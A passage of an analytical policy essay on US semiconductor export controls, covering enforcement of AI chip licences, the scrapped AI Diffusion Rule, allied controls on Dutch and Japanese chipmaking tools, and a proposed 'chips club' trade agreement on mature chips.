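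These safeguards suggest that BIS lacks the staff and budget to do all the checking itself. It has handed much of that work to exporters, testing laboratories and Chinese buyers, some of whom lose money if they find a problem. Reviewing licenses case by case also gives BIS officials more to verify than refusing them outright did. A total ban on a chip is easier to enforce because any such chip found in China is evidence of a violation. Once some H200s are legal there, an inspector who finds one has to work out how it arrived.

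### The worldwide rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration had tried to reduce the need for such detective work by issuing the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many AI chips most of the world could buy. Fortune (2025) quoted Sullivan saying the rule would make it "hard for our strategic competitors to use smuggling and remote access" to get around the controls. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule as an admission that enforcement has practical limits. If officials can't track every chip, they can at least limit the number abroad so that there is little surplus to divert.

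Swanson (2025), in *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread*, reported that the rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under the existing ban. All other countries faced a cap, which they could raise through an agreement with Washington.

Cloud companies such as Microsoft or Google could send chips abroad more freely if they applied for accreditation and met certain security standards. An accredited company had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in the United States or allied countries. It could put no more than 7% in any other single country, so placing the full remaining 25% outside the allied group would have required at least four countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power on US soil,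 as Just Security explained.

The accreditation scheme was modeled on Microsoft's 2024 arrangement with G42, the leading technology company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 got American chips after it sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed Huawei equipment. The scheme would have made large cloud companies responsible for keeping Chinese users away from the chips they managed. Officials liked this, presumably because a few large American companies with lawyers and reputations to protect are much easier to supervise than hundreds of small resellers.

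While the rule was still a draft, Gertz said in a Reuters story carried by the Taipei Times (2024) that country caps would worry American partners and allies who were wary of Washington as a "unilateral arbiter on who gets to access advanced chips critical for AI". His objection to the caps was diplomatic. In the quoted remarks, he did not address the gatekeeper role or dispute that a cap would leave smugglers fewer chips to divert. But allies' objections could also weaken enforcement, because Washington needs foreign customs officers and police to find diverted chips, and governments that resent a quota have less reason to help.

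Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", while Microsoft's president said his company could comply fully. The rule gave companies 120 days to prepare, until mid-May 2025. The Trump administration scrapped it that month, so it was never tested.

### The return to remote access

Scrapping the rule left Chinese companies free to rent the chips they could not import. In their paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, Tang and Tran call cloud access "a path of least resistance" for organisations that can't get the hardware. Renting also involves no smuggling or false customs forms. A bill in Congress would make clear that the government's export control powers cover some foreign use of chips hosted in the United States.

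In the October 2024 episode of their CNAS podcast, *U.S. Chip Controls and the Future of AI Compute*, Gertz and Kilcrease discussed why the aim of denying China computing power had led to an "ever expanding" set of controls. Remote access is a good example of that pressure to expand. If Washington wants to restrict compute, it makes little difference whether the chip is in Shanghai or Johor, and a rule about shipments will always miss some of the compute China can use.

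The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses the same problem as the Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule would have limited the number of chips in most countries, whoever used them, while the new rule depends on who the customer is. This is less offensive to a country like Brazil, which no longer faces a quota. It is also harder to enforce, because the data centre has to know who really owns its customer, and Huawei's use of Sophgo shows how easily a front company can hide that.

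The rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* in TIME (Wang, 2026). This discretion lets officials act against a suspected shell company without first rewriting the rule. But it also makes enforcement easy to relax in a trade negotiation, and Lutnick had described the H20 sales as part of one. The administration announced the rule shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi.

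An investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, has kept attention on whether advanced chips sold in Southeast Asia ended up in Chinese hands. Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, said on 29 November that the controls would be "tightened up" if some of the most advanced chips had, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). He also promised stricter procedures for selling the next generation of chips.

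## Why does Gertz want binding agreements with allies?

Smuggled chips help China for only a few years, because chips wear out or become obsolete. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) therefore argues that lasting leverage lies in the machines that make chips. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire ranked controls on chips and chipmaking tools among the most powerful instruments the United States has in its technology competition with China. But Washington can't keep the tools from China by itself, because many of the best ones come from the Netherlands and Japan.

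How much the United States needs its allies varies by machine. No American lithography company rivals the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. These print the finest circuits, and China can't yet replace them. In etching and deposition, the steps that carve and coat the silicon, American companies make leading machines but compete with Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron. If only the United States restricts sales of these machines, a Chinese factory can buy Japanese ones with little loss, while American companies lose revenue they could have spent on research.

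Kilcrease warned of this three months after the first chip rule, in an article that CNAS (2023) excerpted. Without similar controls elsewhere, she wrote, foreign firms would have "a strong commercial incentive to backfill" what American firms could no longer sell. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes gaps in compliance between American and allied companies, and warns that losing market share could eventually make American firms less competitive.

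### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict

The Biden administration issued the October 2022 rule first and won over the allies afterwards. CNAS (2023) explained that the controls would work only with a matching commitment from Japan and the Netherlands. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the forum for coordinating such rules, was little use because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member. The three governments reached an understanding in early 2023, which they never published, and each then wrote its own rules.

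Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. The Dutch rules took effect that September. The Netherlands had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and it now also required licences for the more advanced immersion lithography machines, the generation before EUV. Immersion machines print through a thin layer of water to sharpen the image. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, which the United States had begun to restrict the year before.

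The older models matter because a factory can print the same layer of a chip in several passes with them and get finer features than one pass allows. This is slow and wastes more silicon, but China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, produced 7-nanometre chips this way without any EUV machines.

War on the Rocks calls the three-way deal "a single tactical victory" and points out that Japan and the Netherlands never matched every part of the American controls. For example, they did not bar their citizens from working in advanced Chinese factories, which affects servicing in particular. Chipmaking tools need regular maintenance and spare parts, often from the company that built them, so a country that allows servicing helps Chinese factories keep using machines that it might now refuse to sell them.

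The allies' controls also mostly cover types of machines, while the American controls cover particular factories and companies as well. An older tool that falls below the Dutch or Japanese threshold can therefore be sold to a factory that Washington has singled out. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, although they can restrict some chips. So even a Dutch official who agrees with Washington about a particular Chinese factory may lack a clear legal basis for refusing the sale.

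### What Gertz and Kilcrease would offer

An ally that closes these gaps gives up sales and gets little in return. A sectoral agreement is a binding deal among several countries on trade and security rules for one industry. It is meant to fix this problem by including both benefits and restrictions.

In May 2025, CNAS's *Semiconductor Imports and U.S. National Security* (2025) proposed such an agreement to the Commerce Department, which was investigating chip imports. Participants would open their markets to one another and align their trade protection, export controls and investment security. Their combined market would be large enough to support competition and research without relying on China. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, asked for a multi-country agreement the same month, partly to give American companies access to foreign markets.

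In a 2026 CNAS report, *A Sectoral Agreement on Semiconductors*, Kilcrease and Gertz present the idea as a way to reinforce American and allied leadership in the industry. In April 2026, they worked out terms for one part of that industry in *Public Comments Submitted in Response to USTR Initiation of Section 301 Investigations*, addressed to the US Trade Representative, the government's trade negotiator. They proposed a "chips club" for mature chips, which are older, widely used designs, mainly logic chips at 28 nanometres and above.

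China's capacity to make mature chips has roughly doubled since 2015, and China accounts for more than half of the expansion companies are planning worldwide. Kilcrease and Gertz concede that the major Chinese factories run about as full as factories elsewhere, so this may not be "excess capacity" as the trade office defines it. They worry that the United States could end up depending on China for chips that its infrastructure and armed forces need. They also attribute part of the problem to the export controls, because China's industry made mature chips a priority as American and allied restrictions on tools held it back at the leading edge.

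US tariffs alone haven't solved this. Chinese chips already face a 50% US tariff, but most arrive inside other goods, which the chip tariff doesn't cover. More generally, the US trade deficit with China in 2025 was the smallest since 2001, while China's surplus with the world reached a record $1.2 trillion. The tariffs had mostly diverted Chinese exports to other markets, where they compete with American exports.

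The club would therefore need the large buyers and producers of chips. Kilcrease and Gertz name the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan alongside the United States, and they mention Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore as important parts of the supply chain. Members would take on these commitments:

- Each government would be able to exclude Chinese mature chips from its own purchases, would keep those purchases open to other members, and would buy chips for defence only from members where possible.
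- Each would have the legal power to keep Chinese mature chips out of critical infrastructure, and would promise not to use it against other members.
- All would charge the same tariff on Chinese mature chips, including chips inside finished products.
- Each would tell the others about its subsidies and shareholdings in chip companies. If it hid a subsidy, the others could put duties on the chips it paid for.
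- Each would have a programme for restricting its companies' investments in Chinese mature chip factories.

In return, members' chips would enter each other's markets free of tariffs. European and American chipmakers, for example, would be protected from cheap Chinese competition at home and have tariff-free access to each other's customers. The aim is to stop Chinese chips from driving out everyone else's, not to eliminate them from ordinary products.

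The plan depends on the size of the combined market. Governments directly buy only about 1% of chips, so their purchasing rules alone can't sustain a factory. The United States has about 8% of the world's capacity for mature chips, and forecasters expect that share to reach only 10% by 2032, so it can't supply itself either. Kilcrease and Gertz say that a buyers' club of the United States, Europe, Japan and others would account for a "strong majority" of world chip consumption. By their figures, the United States and the EU account for 45%, so even a bare majority requires other members. Kilcrease told a hearing on the same investigation that large consumer countries would need a real incentive to join, which meant low or no American tariffs for those that aligned their standards and their tariffs on China.

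The promises should be binding because a chip factory takes years to build and longer to pay for itself. A company that builds one in Germany because Chinese chips face a tariff needs some assurance that the tariff will outlast the next election.

The chips club covers purchasing, imports, tariffs, subsidies and investment, but not export controls, which the 2025 CNAS submission included. It would not require the Netherlands to block the export of any lithography machines. Leaving them out makes some sense for mature chips, since the American controls on tools concentrate on advanced factories. But it means that the most detailed terms in the comments address a side effect of the export controls and do not narrow the gap between American and allied controls.

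The club could be a first step towards closing that gap if learning to coordinate tariffs makes it easier for governments to coordinate licences. Kilcrease and Gertz similarly see the American effort to negotiate a critical minerals agreement, which might include price floors and investment incentives, as a template for other sectors.

Gertz has also worked on a different incentive, the export of American AI technology. In recommendations listed by CNAS (2026), he and his three co-authors called the federal AI export programme "ambitious and essential". A partner that builds its data centres around American technology has more reason to stay on good terms with the United States, though it may also worry more about depending on the country.

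### Would the promises hold?

In *Getting U.S. Trade Deals To Spur Economic Security Co-Operation*, Gertz himself warned that a binding promise does not guarantee aligned policy. The American trade agreement with Taiwan illustrates this. In *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, Yee (2026) asks what the agreement's language about "alignment" requires.

Taiwan could align with American controls by copying the current list of controlled goods, updating its own list whenever Washington does, or trying to reach the same decision on each licence. The last would be the most useful and the hardest to put in a treaty. American policy also changes. When BIS eased its licensing policy for some AI chips in January 2026, an ally that had copied the old policy would have become stricter than the United States, and it isn't obvious whether that ally would then be out of alignment.

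The chips club avoids some of this because many of its promises are easy to check. Anyone can look up a tariff rate, and a company that loses a government contract will complain. Members can punish a member that breaks its promises without going to court, by taxing its subsidised chips or ending its tariff-free access. An export control is much harder to monitor. A government can leave the rule in place but approve most licence applications, and outsiders rarely see the individual decisions.

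But two of the club's commitments are open to Gertz's own objection. On investment, members would need a programme that "covers, or could cover" mature chips in China, so a government could qualify by passing a law and never using it. On infrastructure, members would need the authority to block Chinese chips, but they would not have to use it. Kilcrease and Gertz note that two American agencies already have programmes that could block these chips, and that neither has used them for this purpose. A better draft would commit members to particular restrictions by a particular date, though it would probably attract fewer members.

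### Pressure from Congress and a looser club

Some members of Congress would rather pressure allies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would extend American restrictions if allies did not align their own. Under a March draft, officials would first have to ask allied suppliers for "countrywide controls" on certain tools, or for other rules with the same practical effect. Countrywide controls matter because a rule that covers only named factories lets a Chinese company order a machine for one plant and move it to another. Officials would also have to ask allies to refuse all licences for exports to certain Chinese facilities and for servicing equipment there, the gaps that the 2023 deal left open.

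The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and the demands have varied since. The demands in a June amendment were only a presumption of denial for exports to key facilities and a licence requirement for servicing, with no statement that officials should refuse those licences. A Senate bill on the same subject describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" as the best and most sustainable route. That is close to what Gertz and Kilcrease want, although the Senate bill concerns export controls on tools, while the detailed terms they propose concern trade in chips.

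Washington could carry out the threat through the foreign direct product rule, which could cover the many Dutch and Japanese machines that contain American parts or technology. When the Biden administration extended the rule to more tools in December 2024, it exempted equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands. Ending the exemption might get results faster than negotiating would, but it would also give toolmakers a reason to replace their American parts, and each one that succeeded would leave Washington with less control.

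The threat of the MATCH Act could still help Washington reach a sectoral agreement. An ally that expects the United States to block a sale anyway gives up less by agreeing to block it, so it might ask for less in return. This works only if the threat is credible and the ally doesn't resent it enough to refuse on principle. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also want the United States to rally its partners to keep these tools from China, because the tools could help its military.

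The Trump administration's group, Pax Silica, asks for much less. Its members are countries with important roles in the AI supply chain, and the Netherlands joined in June 2026. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, reported that the MATCH Act was still a source of tension. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure. It set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

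A government can sign a declaration like that without telling any company to give up a customer, which helps explain why Washington got the signatures. The working groups might eventually produce common controls, but for now the Netherlands can belong to Pax Silica and license the same machines as before.

### Why allies hesitate

China accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024. Tariff-free access for chips would not replace those sales, because ASML sells chipmaking machines. The chips club might reduce its sales further, since it would shrink the export market for the Chinese factories that buy ASML's older models. Dutch chipmakers would benefit, but they have different shareholders.

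In Europe, different governments also control the two halves of the bargain. The European Union sets tariffs for all its members, while the Dutch government decides on ASML's licences. If Washington offered lower tariffs in return for tighter controls on lithography, the EU would negotiate the benefit for 27 countries, but the Netherlands would bear most of the cost. Kilcrease and Gertz see another difficulty in the "Buy Europe" policies that Europe is already pursuing, partly to become less dependent on the United States for defence. They hope the club could correct this by giving both sides a larger market, but a government that wants independence from Washington may not want to share a larger market with it.

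Allies also have reasons to doubt that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. It has asked them to forgo sales to China on security grounds while licensing Nvidia to sell the H20 and H200 there and taking a share of the proceeds. A Dutch minister might reasonably ask why ASML should accept stricter treatment than Nvidia. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, argues that such deals are displacing American technology policy. She recounts that Trump first demanded 20% of the H20 revenue and accepted less after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive.

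The tariff offer is uncertain too. Kilcrease and Gertz would give tariff relief to countries that align their policies, but the administration has tended to give it to companies that build factories in America. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* describes a deal with Taiwan that ties relief on chips to investment in the United States. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports plans for a broad chip tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing. If a European company can avoid the tariff by building a plant in Texas, its government has less reason to accept new restrictions on China in exchange for the same exemption. Tariff-free access would also be worth little without a broad tariff, so the club needs one high enough to make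 membership attractive, and a president willing to waive it for members that haven't built factories in the United States.

Domestic politics could make such a president hard to find. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that proposed a similar partnership in July, expects Republican protectionists to oppose opening the market, free traders to reject the restrictions, and many foreign policy experts to find the plan too aggressive towards China.

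More recently, the November 2026 rule showed Southeast Asia how quickly American terms can change. It covered three of the four countries in the region that Kilcrease and Gertz had named in April as important to the chip supply chain. Singapore, one of the three, soon agreed with the United States to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Singapore was negotiating to keep access that had not required a licence a few weeks earlier. This gives it good reason to want any future American promise to be binding, and some reason to doubt that a binding promise would be enough.
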